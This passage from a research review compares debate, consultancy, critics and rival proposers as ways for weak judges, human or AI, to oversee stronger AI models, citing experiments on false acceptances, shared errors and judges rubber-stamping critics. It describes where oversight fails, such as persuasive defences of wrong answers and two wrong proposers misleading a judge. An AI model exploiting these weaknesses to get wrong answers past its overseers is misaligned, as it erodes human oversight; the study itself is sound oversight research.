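Kenton and colleagues also tested judges when the AI defended the answer it preferred. Overall, judges were then at least as accurate with a consultant as with a debate. But when a second AI argued against the answer, judges were much better at spotting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. The consultancy baseline with assigned answers obscures this trade-off because wrong answers are so common in it.

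### Explaining both sides of a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured the same trade-off in people by asking 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Others saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The single explanation gave ChatGPT's real verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims, so this comparison avoids the problem of a consultant who has to argue for a wrong answer.

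When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people were right 35% of the time if they saw only that verdict and its explanation, and 56% of the time if they saw both sides. When the verdict was right, seeing both sides reduced their accuracy from 87% to 73%. With 22% of verdicts wrong, showing both sides would lower overall accuracy by about 6 points. It would raise accuracy only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 40% of the time. A person who considers false acceptances much worse than false rejections might still prefer to see both sides.

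People who read evidence from Wikipedia instead of AI-written explanations were 54% accurate when ChatGPT was wrong, about the same as people who saw both explanations. When ChatGPT was right, they were 79% accurate, which was somewhat better. They took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read a single explanation.

ChatGPT was also not very good at arguing for the wrong side. It sometimes wrote that a claim was true when the researchers had asked it to explain why the claim was false. In about a quarter of their written reasons, people who saw both explanations said that the two sides agreed, and many adopted the shared answer. People would not get this clue from a model that could argue equally well for either side.

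A more recent experiment tested arguments for and against an answer without requiring a rival answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems themselves. With 25 people in each condition, those who saw arguments on both sides judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

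People who read the AI's full reasoning also reached 60.4%, but they made different mistakes. The published figures imply that they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, while those who saw both sides accepted about 47%. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 58%, from 53% with no explanation.

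## One answer with a critic compared with two rival answers

A failing test proves that the tree program is wrong, but a disagreement with a rival program proves only that at least one of the two is wrong. How much the judge can learn from the disagreement depends on how reliable the rival is.

### What a disagreement proves

Suppose two AIs each get 70% of questions right, make their mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. Both are right on 49% of the questions, and they disagree on the other 51%. Only the first AI is right on 21% of the questions, only the second on another 21%, and neither on 9%. When they disagree, the chance that the first AI is right therefore falls from 70% to 21 in 51, or about 41%, and the chance that both are wrong is about 18%. A valid test that the first AI's answer fails would lower its chance of being right to zero.

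A more accurate rival is more informative. If the second AI is right 90% of the time, then when the two disagree, the first has only a 19% chance of being right and the second has a 73% chance. But a judge with access to an AI that accurate should probably have asked it for the original proposal.

When two AIs make the same mistake, as copies of one model often do, there is no disagreement to warn the judge.

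Two answers can also disagree when both are correct. For the input "3 6", the right tree is a chain, but vertex 2 can be above or below vertex 3, so two correct programs may print different lists of parents. The judge has to know enough about the task to see that both lists are valid.

A rival program can still help the judge find a test. The judge can run both programs on thousands of small inputs, pick an input where one prints "Yes" and the other prints "No", and work out the right output by hand. This gives the judge the same evidence a good critic would have supplied, but someone has to write a second program first.

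Plans are different because more than one may be acceptable. In the bakery example, five new shops would cost $2 million and earn $400,000 a year. Suppose that forecast is sound, but a central kitchen would earn $600,000 a year for the same money. A critic who examines the shop plan correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and the managers approve it. The rival plan doesn't expose an error either, but it shows the managers that they could earn $200,000 more a year.

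The value of a rival answer depends partly on what the judge is deciding. A judge who wants to know whether a program works doesn't need a second program if a critic finds the bug, but one who wants the best use of $2 million needs to see other uses for it.

### Solving and checking

A critic has an easier task than a rival proposer. A critic of the tree program has to find one input on which it fails, while a rival proposer has to write a program that handles every input. Elasky and colleagues measured this difference by having the same models solve tasks and judge answers. The models solved between 60% and 74% of the tasks on their own, depending on the model and the type of task, but judged between 76% and 91% of answers correctly.

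These percentages aren't directly comparable, because judging an answer is a yes-or-no question. A model that solves 70% of its tasks could approve all its answers without reading them and be right 70% of the time. The gap is still informative, because a model can only beat that score by telling some wrong answers from right ones.

If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks and correctly judges 85 of its 100 answers, it makes 15 mistakes as a judge. Even if it approves a wrong answer each time, it still objects to the other 15 of its 30 wrong answers. To supply a correct rival answer as often, a second copy of the model would have to solve 15 of the 30 tasks that the first copy failed. It may well solve fewer, because these are the hard tasks.

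A developer who needs a working program quickly might still prefer ten correct rival answers to 15 correct objections, while one who only wants to keep broken code out of a product would prefer the objections.

### Seven ways to present the answers

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment that included both a critic and a rival proposer. The stronger AIs chose their own positions, so neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Weaker AIs acted as judges, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B.

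The judges worked in seven formats, which differ in how many answers and what arguments they saw.

| Format | Answers shown | Arguments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | None | None |
| One answer, no arguments | One | None |
| Single consultancy | One | The proposer's defence |
| Proposer-critic debate | One | An exchange between proposer and critic |
| Two answers, no arguments | Two | None |
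| Dual consultancy | Two | A separate defence of each |
| Dual-proposer debate | Two | An exchange between the proposers |

In the debates, the AIs first gave their answers and then made two rounds of simultaneous speeches. When there were two answers, the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong.

The tasks came from BigCodeBench+ and ARC-AGI, which both have known answers. BigCodeBench+ contains programming tasks with automatic tests. ARC-AGI contains puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The programming tasks were much easier for these models. Both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of the programming rounds and 44% of the puzzle rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67% and 6%.

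Elasky and Nakasako also varied how the AIs prepared their speeches. In half the conditions, the AI gave the first speech it wrote, and in the other half it wrote four and gave the one with the highest score. With two collections, two pairs of models, two ways of preparing speeches, and one or two proposers, there were 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy.

#### Debate mostly lost

Judges were less accurate with debate than with the matching form of consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Four were ties. Judges were more accurate with debate only on the puzzles, with a single proposer and a critic, when GPT-5-mini could choose the best of four speeches. They were then right 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for consultancy.

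Debate did badly in both formats, though slightly less badly with a critic than with two rival proposers. With two proposers, debate did significantly worse in six of eight comparisons and made no difference in two. If the overall count uses the same standard, debate with one proposer and a critic must have done worse in five of its eight comparisons, made no difference in two and done better in one.

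The arguments seem to have been the problem. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the answers did as well as or better than judges who also saw arguments. Showing the answers alone was significantly better than either kind of debate on the programming tasks, and matched the best of the other formats on the puzzles. Judges did better when they saw a stronger model's answer than when they worked alone, but adding arguments brought no measurable further gain.

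Choosing the best of four speeches helped debate on the puzzles but did little for consultancy. With one proposer and GPT-5-mini, debate rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, while consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Most of debate's improvement came from fewer false acceptances. But on the programming tasks, two of the single-proposer comparisons significantly favoured consultancy. Better criticism may make debate effective on hard tasks, but one win in 16 comparisons is weak evidence for that.

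On the hardest questions, answers were 18.4 percentage points more accurate in debate with a critic than in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the critic making the proposer deal with possible flaws. But judges' verdicts were more accurate with consultancy, even on these questions.

#### When both answers are wrong

Debate hurt judges' accuracy most when both answers were wrong. On the programming tasks, when both of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, judges ruled correctly 62% of the time with dual consultancy but only 11% with dual-proposer debate. Judges accepted 90% of all wrong answers in these debates, compared with 39% in dual consultancy and 30% when they saw the two answers without any arguments.

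Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. This can't be the whole explanation, because a judge who always endorsed exactly one of two wrong answers would accept 50% of them, not 90%. The judge must have endorsed both most of the time. This fits their observation, from preliminary data, that judges were biased towards ruling both answers correct.

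One possible reason is that the two proposers, which were copies of the same model, often agreed, and their mistakes overlapped heavily. Elasky and Nakasako report a success rate of nearly 84% on the programming tasks, with both answers right in 82% of rounds. If 84% is the rate for each proposer, both were wrong in about 14% of rounds (100 − 84 − 84 + 82). If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong in fewer than 3%. When both copies misread a task in the same way, the judge sees no disagreement between them, and a weak judge may take their agreement as confirmation.

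The judge saw two answers in both formats, so the presence of a rival answer doesn't explain the drop from 62% to 11%. The formats differed only in whether the proposers responded to each other. The comparison therefore shows that an exchange between two wrong proposers can mislead a weak judge much more than two separate defences do. It doesn't show that one answer with a critic would have been safer than two answers.

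Some of the errors may also come from the answer key. Of the 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Elasky and Nakasako repaired the collection before these experiments, which raised the accuracy of the judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 points. Any broken tests they missed would appear disproportionately among the both-wrong cases, because a broken test fails every correct program. A judge that correctly accepted both programs would then be marked wrong.

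The debates helped to expose these faults. When two models examined each other's programs, their disagreements often pointed to a real ambiguity in the task, a benefit of rival answers that a score for verdicts doesn't measure. For example, if "sort the customers by name" could mean first name or surname, two programs that sort differently may both be reasonable, and the person who wrote the instruction needs to know that.

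#### How much both-wrong cases matter

Judges' weakness when both answers are wrong does little harm if such cases are rare. Suppose that judges are right 95% of the time in all other cases, in either format, and that the rates of 11% and 62% apply in both-wrong cases. If s is the share of both-wrong cases, overall accuracy is 0.95(1 − s) + 0.11s with dual-proposer debate and 0.95(1 − s) + 0.62s with dual consultancy.

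| Share of both-wrong cases | Accuracy with dual-proposer debate | Accuracy with dual consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 93% |
| 14% | 83% | 90% |
| 40% | 61% | 82% |

At 5%, a developer might not notice the difference in an ordinary trial. At 40%, debate gets more than twice as many cases wrong. The 95% is an assumption, and judges might behave differently on harder tasks, where two wrong answers are more likely to conflict. Still, the calculation shows why a test on easy questions can make a format look safe when it isn't. Trials that guarantee one right answer also provide little evidence about this risk, because they set s to zero.

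People usually want oversight most where s is high. If an AI rarely makes mistakes on a task, the judge can accept its answers and seldom be wrong. On a task that most AIs fail, a second AI will often fail too, and the judge's main job is to notice that both answers are wrong.

### Why the researchers stopped using two proposers

Elasky and Nakasako later dropped dual-proposer debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post written with Naman Goyal, they explain that they did so because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge assesses each only on the quality of their final answer.

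Suppose two AIs each write a tree program, the judge rules on each program separately, and each AI gets credit if its own program passes. The first AI gains nothing by finding the "3 3" bug in the second AI's program, so both may as well spend their speeches praising their own work. In the original debate game, only one side can win, so the first AI has a reason to look for the bug.

A critic with no program of its own can't do this. Its only job is to assess the other AI's answer, so everything it writes is about that answer. This advantage of the critic's role doesn't depend on whether criticism is easier than solving.

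The researchers could have changed the scoring instead, for example by rewarding an AI for exposing a rival's mistake, so the problem is with this version of dual-proposer debate rather than with rival answers in general. Results improved after they switched to a critic, but they also changed the models and the tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the critic alone. Elasky and colleagues later found that, on programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant was not a reliable substitute for a critic, which hints that a critic adds something a second answer doesn't.

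The requirement to object also helps explain why a second debater made judges better at spotting wrong answers in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The second debater had to oppose the first, so it defended the right answer whenever the first chose the wrong one. Two proposers who choose their answers freely may both be wrong, and neither has to object to the other's answer.

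### Why the formats are hard to compare

The judge does a different task in proposer-critic debate than in dual-proposer debate, so comparing the judge's accuracy in the two does not isolate the effect of a rival.

The accuracy of a judge who understands nothing can vary by 20 points depending on the setup and how verdicts are counted. Suppose each AI is right 70% of the time, with both right in 60% of cases and both wrong in 20%. With one proposer, a judge who approves every answer is 70% accurate. With two, this judge is still 70% accurate if the researcher counts each verdict separately, but only 60% accurate if both verdicts in a case must be right. In an assigned-side debate, the judge has to pick one answer, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

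The formats also differ in how readily judges approve answers. Elasky and colleagues describe one consultancy condition in which the judge agreed with the consultant every time and scored 60.8%, because the consultant was right that often. Macro-F1 doesn't fully solve this problem because, as a commenter on their post pointed out, it also depends on how often the judge says yes. The researchers responded with a measure on which random guessing scores zero however often the judge approves. Debate kept its advantage on this measure in the pairings where it had helped.

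Elasky and Nakasako avoided most of these problems in February by comparing each form of debate with its own form of consultancy, so that the judge saw the same number of answers in both. This is a fair test of debate, but it can't measure what a rival answer adds, because each comparison includes one in both conditions or in neither.

A cleaner experiment would give every judge the same proposal and ask for a verdict on that proposal alone. One group would also get a critique. A second would get the same critique and a rival answer, and would be told clearly that the rival might be wrong too. A third could get a critique as long as the second group's critique and rival combined, because extra length alone may help or distract judges. Any difference in false acceptances or false rejections between the second and third groups would then come from the rival.

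No published trial with human judges appears to have varied only whether the challenger had to propose a rival answer. The management experiments come closest, but their devil's advocates and dialectical inquirers also differed in other ways, such as whether they worked from opposed assumptions. Newer studies sometimes mix the two roles without comparing them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an AI joins a group choosing between job applicants. Its instructions describe it as a devil's advocate but require it to pick another candidate who can rival the group's favourite and give strong reasons for that person. If the group changes its mind, nobody can tell whether the challenge or the alternative caused the change.

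*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports another trial that varied the help people received, though none of it came from a critic. One form of help, called Top-2, showed people the model's own answers. It made them much more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, Top-2 didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and 61% of them adopted the model's suggestion. Showing people more of a model's own answers is evidently not enough to make them reject a wrong one, but this result doesn't show whether an independent rival would do better.

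### Choosing between research proposals

Unlike the coding experiments, a choice between two research plans has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make such choices about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research could help anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test had not thought of.

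Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, so choosing between them should be relatively easy.

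Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the rest did not clearly beat guessing. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better, so the standard is the opinion of a few experienced people. Still, it is hard to trust an AI judge to choose between proposals if it can't predict those opinions.

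Baig and colleagues also had the models score each proposal without seeing the other. Claude Fable 5 then picked the preferred proposal 58% of the time, compared with 60% when it saw both. That is a difference of about two pairs, so showing the rival proposal made no detectable difference. This is about as close as the research comes to testing whether a judge sees more when it can compare answers. One model's results on 92 pairs can't settle the question, but a large benefit from comparison should have been visible.

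Comparison also caused problems. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also did worse when both proposals answered the same question, as rival proposals normally do. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions and 60% overall, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models' explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs, a gain of only about three pairs out of 18.

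Judging a single proposal has a different weakness, because the judge has to decide how good a proposal must be to accept it. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, accepted all of the research proposals that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of weak proposals caught to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. A judge choosing the better of two proposals doesn't need this standard, but both may be weak, and *TASTE*'s format doesn't let the judge reject both.

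People found these judgments hard too. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the rate was 49% across all judgments and 68% for those that researchers then held with strong confidence.

In the recordings of those discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A critic could resolve both kinds by quoting a passage or naming a paper. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on future models, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. A critic can explain these disagreements, but neither a critic nor a rival proposal can prove either researcher wrong.

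## When judges check a challenge and when they defer to it

A critic who quotes a misread passage or supplies a failing input makes an error much easier to confirm, but the judge still has to check the evidence. A judge who doesn't check learns only that the critic disagrees, and has to decide whom to believe. In the main study by Elasky and colleagues, from May 2026, critics helped some AI judges a great deal and others not at all, and the researchers traced the difference partly to whether the judges did any checking.

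### When a critic helped

The study compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, using five pairings of a stronger AI and a weaker judge. In the debates, the stronger model played both proposer and critic. Three pairings worked on 976 programming-contest problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

The table gives macro-F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The critics' scores follow from their published error rates and show how well a judge would do by always copying the critic.

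| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Judge sees only the answer | Judge with consultancy | Critic's own verdicts | Judge with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 66 | 69 | 86 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 72 | 77 | 90 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62 | 62 | 74 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 79 | 78 | 73 | 79 |
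| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 73 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With Qwen3.5-122B, the gain fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic and the judge must each meet a different condition. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is from the answer alone. The critic led by 12 to 20 points in the three successful pairings. In the other two, it was about 6 points behind in one and less than 1 point ahead in the other. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at judging answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including the two unsuccessful ones.

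The judge must treat the critic's words as claims to check. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing a program on an input. In the successful pairings, the judge did its own work in 91% to 100% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges more often just summarised what the debaters had written.

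No person checked the reviewer's labels, and each figure for programs comes from fewer than 90 verdicts, but a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error. The bigger problem is that the two conditions always held or failed together. A judge gains little from a critic no better than itself, however carefully it checks the objections, so the critic's advantage alone could explain all five results. A better test would give the gpt-oss judge a much stronger critic and see whether it still failed to benefit.

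### Fewer false acceptances

Debate beat consultancy mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong programs. These false acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts with Qwen3.5-122B, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. False rejections did not increase. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate.

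Consultancy had caused some of the errors that debate removed. When the Opus judge saw only the answer, 16.0% of its verdicts were false acceptances and 21.0% were false rejections. The consultant's defence cut false rejections to 2.5% by helping the judge recognise correct solutions, but it also made wrong ones more convincing. In debate, which added a critic, false rejections fell to 0.8% and false acceptances were only slightly higher than with no arguments. For this judge, the main benefit of debate over seeing only the answer was that it rejected far fewer correct solutions.

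### Checks that go wrong

In one exchange, gpt-oss-120B had written a program that printed 4 for the input 0, where the right output was 1. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then made a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for the input 0 because of a special rule that the program did not actually contain. The judge dismissed the critic's objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

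This judge sided with the proposer because of a test it had made up. It neither checked the challenge nor deferred to the critic. Running the program once would have shown who was right, so a tool that runs code may help such a judge more than a better-argued critique.

When judges accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle, at least 89% of the time they had adopted the proposer's rule and checked only that the answer followed it. For example, one consultant said that the solution consisted of four copies of the input grid, two of them mirrored. The judge rechecked rows the consultant had already gone through and found that they matched, but never tested the rule on the puzzle example that breaks it. In a debate on the same puzzle, the critic raised an objection and then abandoned it, but the judge tested the objection against all five examples and correctly rejected the answer.

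Critics wrongly objected to correct answers in 3% to 11% of the programming cases, but in less than 2% of the puzzle cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a faulty trace through a program looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it, while an invented puzzle rule has to fit several examples. One critic left out a step that updates a counter and concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

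Telling a judge to check can also backfire. The original instructions told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example themselves. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it for a supposed bug that the preceding line of code prevents. Removing the sceptical instructions raised this judge's score with consultancy from 69 to 77 but barely changed its score with debate, so debate's advantage halved. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because it more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read.

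### One critique did as well as a full debate

The judges gained nothing measurable from the two rounds of rebuttals. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals also cut the cost from about 6 cents to 2 cents per program with Qwen3.5-122B, and from $1.55 to 76 cents per puzzle with Opus.

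Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, mostly by making it more likely to accept. They moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

A rebuttal should matter when the critic is wrong and the proposer can show why, as with the missing counter step. Such cases may be too rare to affect the average. Human judges may need the rebuttal more than these models did. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the judges' mistakes in human debates involved a judge stopping after one round. For AI judges ruling on finished answers, though, the evidence favours spending the money on one good critique.

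### New results and a disputed measure

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on competition mathematics, each tested on more than 700 problems. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five successes in eight. With Qwen3.5-122B, the judge's macro-F1 was 69 with debate, 54 with consultancy and 64 with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 75 with debate, 68 with consultancy and 75 with the answer alone, so debate only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

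The commenter who questioned macro-F1 worried that it rewards judges for giving a more even mix of verdicts. Suppose half of the answers are right and two judges guess at random. The judge who guesses "correct" half of the time has a macro-F1 of 50, while the one who guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores only about 40. Since consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, some of debate's apparent gain could come from this effect.

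The researchers replied with a calculation for Qwen3.5-122B's programs. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who accepted answers at random at those rates would score 49.8 and 48.7, a difference of about 1 point. The actual difference was 14 points.

They also used Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1, so random guessing scores zero. Debate's advantage on this measure was statistically significant in all five successful pairings. They also reported gains in balanced accuracy (the average of the same two shares) and ordinary accuracy.

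| Proposer and tasks | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 15.7 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 14.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, mathematics | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, mathematics | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The gains appear on every measure, but the commenter's concern about their size is valid. For Qwen3.5-122B on mathematics, a gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1 corresponds to only 2.5 more correct verdicts per 100.

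### Signs of rubber-stamping

The June update also compared how often judges were right when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Judge right when critic was right | Judge right when critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's better judgment, which the judge is probably just "rubber stamping". The largest gap is in a pairing where debate had worked well.

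A second experiment in the May paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The judge's score rose from 69 to 81 with consultancy but stayed at about 84 with debate, so adding the critic raised the score by only 3 points instead of 14. Across both judges and both sets of instructions, the debate score stayed between 83 and 85, close to the critic's own 86, as one would expect if the judge mostly adopted the critic's verdict.

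But a judge that always copied the critic would be right exactly when the critic was, and these judges overruled a wrong critic about half the time. The questions that critics get wrong are also likely to be harder, so judges would do worse on them even without reading the critique. Measuring deference properly would require the same judge's verdicts on the same questions with and without the critic.

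A judge could do its own work in 98% of correct verdicts and still be rubber-stamping, because the reviewer recorded only whether a verdict contained such work, and a judge can write out a trace that leads to what the critic has already pointed out. The judge in the tree example did more than that, since it found the input "3 3" after its critic had approved the program.

If a judge only repeats the critic's verdict, a developer could save money by using the critic alone. The judge is useful when it catches the critic's mistakes, which is harder if both miss the same kinds of errors. In all of these pairings, the judge and the critic came from the same model family.

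### Getting people to consider the other side

People can also stick with the first account they hear. After explaining how a hypothetical event might happen, people think it more likely, even though they know it is hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation bias. Someone who has just worked through a proposer's account of why a program is right may similarly become more confident that it is.

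*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two ways to reduce bias in how people weigh new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In two experiments with 150 participants, Lord and colleagues told some people to consider the opposite possibility and gave others materials that made it more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

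This suggests that a reviewer needs a specific task more than a reminder to be objective. For example, "Find an input on which this program fails" may work better than "review this program carefully". A written critique is closer to the materials that made the opposite more noticeable, because the reader doesn't have to think of the opposite unprompted. A critic can point out that the answer may be wrong without supplying another answer.

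In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested whether an alternative has to be the opposite of the first outcome to reduce bias. In three experiments, people explained one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event and then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias toward the first, even when the two weren't opposites. For example, a pupil who moves from special education to an ordinary class might do better, do worse or stay the same. On this account, someone who has explained why the pupil would improve can correct for the resulting bias by explaining why nothing would change.

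Hirt and Markman found that people went on to consider further outcomes they had not been asked to explain. They designed the experiments to distinguish this from two other explanations, that people averaged the two outcomes or that they became confused and chose the middle of the scale. In the third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative.

For AI oversight, this is an argument for rival proposals. Even if a plausible rival answer is also wrong, it might make the judge less attached to the first answer and lead them to consider a third possibility, which they need to do when both answers are wrong. An obviously bad rival program would probably help much less.

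But Hirt and Markman's participants wrote the explanations themselves, while a judge usually reads someone else's. In Schwenk's 1984 experiment, reading a critique reduced the expert's influence, but reading a counterplan did not. The weak AI judges in the dual-proposer debates also accepted most wrong answers, even though they saw a rival each time. A rival may therefore work better if the judge has to engage with it, for example by explaining how it could be right before giving a verdict.

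Like Schwenk's experiment, these studies also measured how far people's judgments shifted, not how often their verdicts were right.

### Letting the AIs settle it first

Another approach spares a weak judge from having to settle the dispute. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AIs answer questions independently and kept the questions that exactly one of them got right. The AIs then looked for the crux, the premise or step that caused their disagreement. At each turn, an AI could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge then read the exchange and gave an answer.

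On hard questions from three expert-level tests, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two AIs, 49.2% with a debate in which neither AI could change its answer, and 19.6% without help.

The judge contributed very little to the result. Jiang and colleagues recorded 619 cases with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The AIs reached agreement in 607 of them, and the judge adopted their answer in all but two of those. Sometimes the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, and the judge almost always accepted it. Always trusting the better AI in each pair would have made the judge right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the new method.

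The method helped the weakest judges most. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, the method raised their accuracy by 6.3 points compared with debate, but lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups of judges. When the AIs settle a dispute first, judges who could have followed it lose information. Accepting the AIs' agreement may still be better for judges who couldn't have followed the dispute, provided both AIs are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume.

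For the judge, the outcome is much like that of the expert approach. The experiment hardly tested the more interesting possibility, that the AIs would narrow a dispute to one point the judge could check, because they still disagreed at the end in only 12 of the 619 cases.

### What a check is worth

A judge who does check can still accept a false claim, either because the check misses the error or because the judge carries it out wrongly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) define q as the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c as the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. Even if a false claim passes every check carried out wrongly, its overall chance of passing is at most 1 − c(1 − q).

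Their main example is an organiser who asks an AI for a conference schedule without conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks just one. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, they have a 99% chance of missing the problem, so q is 0.99. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, a bad schedule could pass each check with a probability of up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.1%. The organiser would have to require 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%.

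More checks also mean more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. Even someone who makes a mistake in 1% of checks, independently each time, would have less than a 4% chance of completing 332 checks without one.

A critic can replace this search with one comparison. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Once a critic mentions Lee, the organiser can confirm the conflict in seconds. A second schedule would help less, since two sound schedules can differ in many places. But if the critic finds nothing, the organiser again has to trust the critic or check at random.

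Breaking a large check into small ones can help if the small ones are easy enough. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). A person could multiply the matrices again, which would expose any error if done correctly. With an assumed 93.8% chance of doing it correctly, the risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. The person could instead run five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half of the time. With about a 99% chance of carrying out each test correctly, the maximum risk falls to 3.3%. However, the minimum chance of accepting a correct product also falls, from 93.8% to 91.1%.

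The reliability figures are assumptions, and no people took part. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the researchers' target of at most 5% false acceptances.

They also ran simulations in which one AI questioned another and could accept or reject its answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

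## What happens when AI challengers are trained to win

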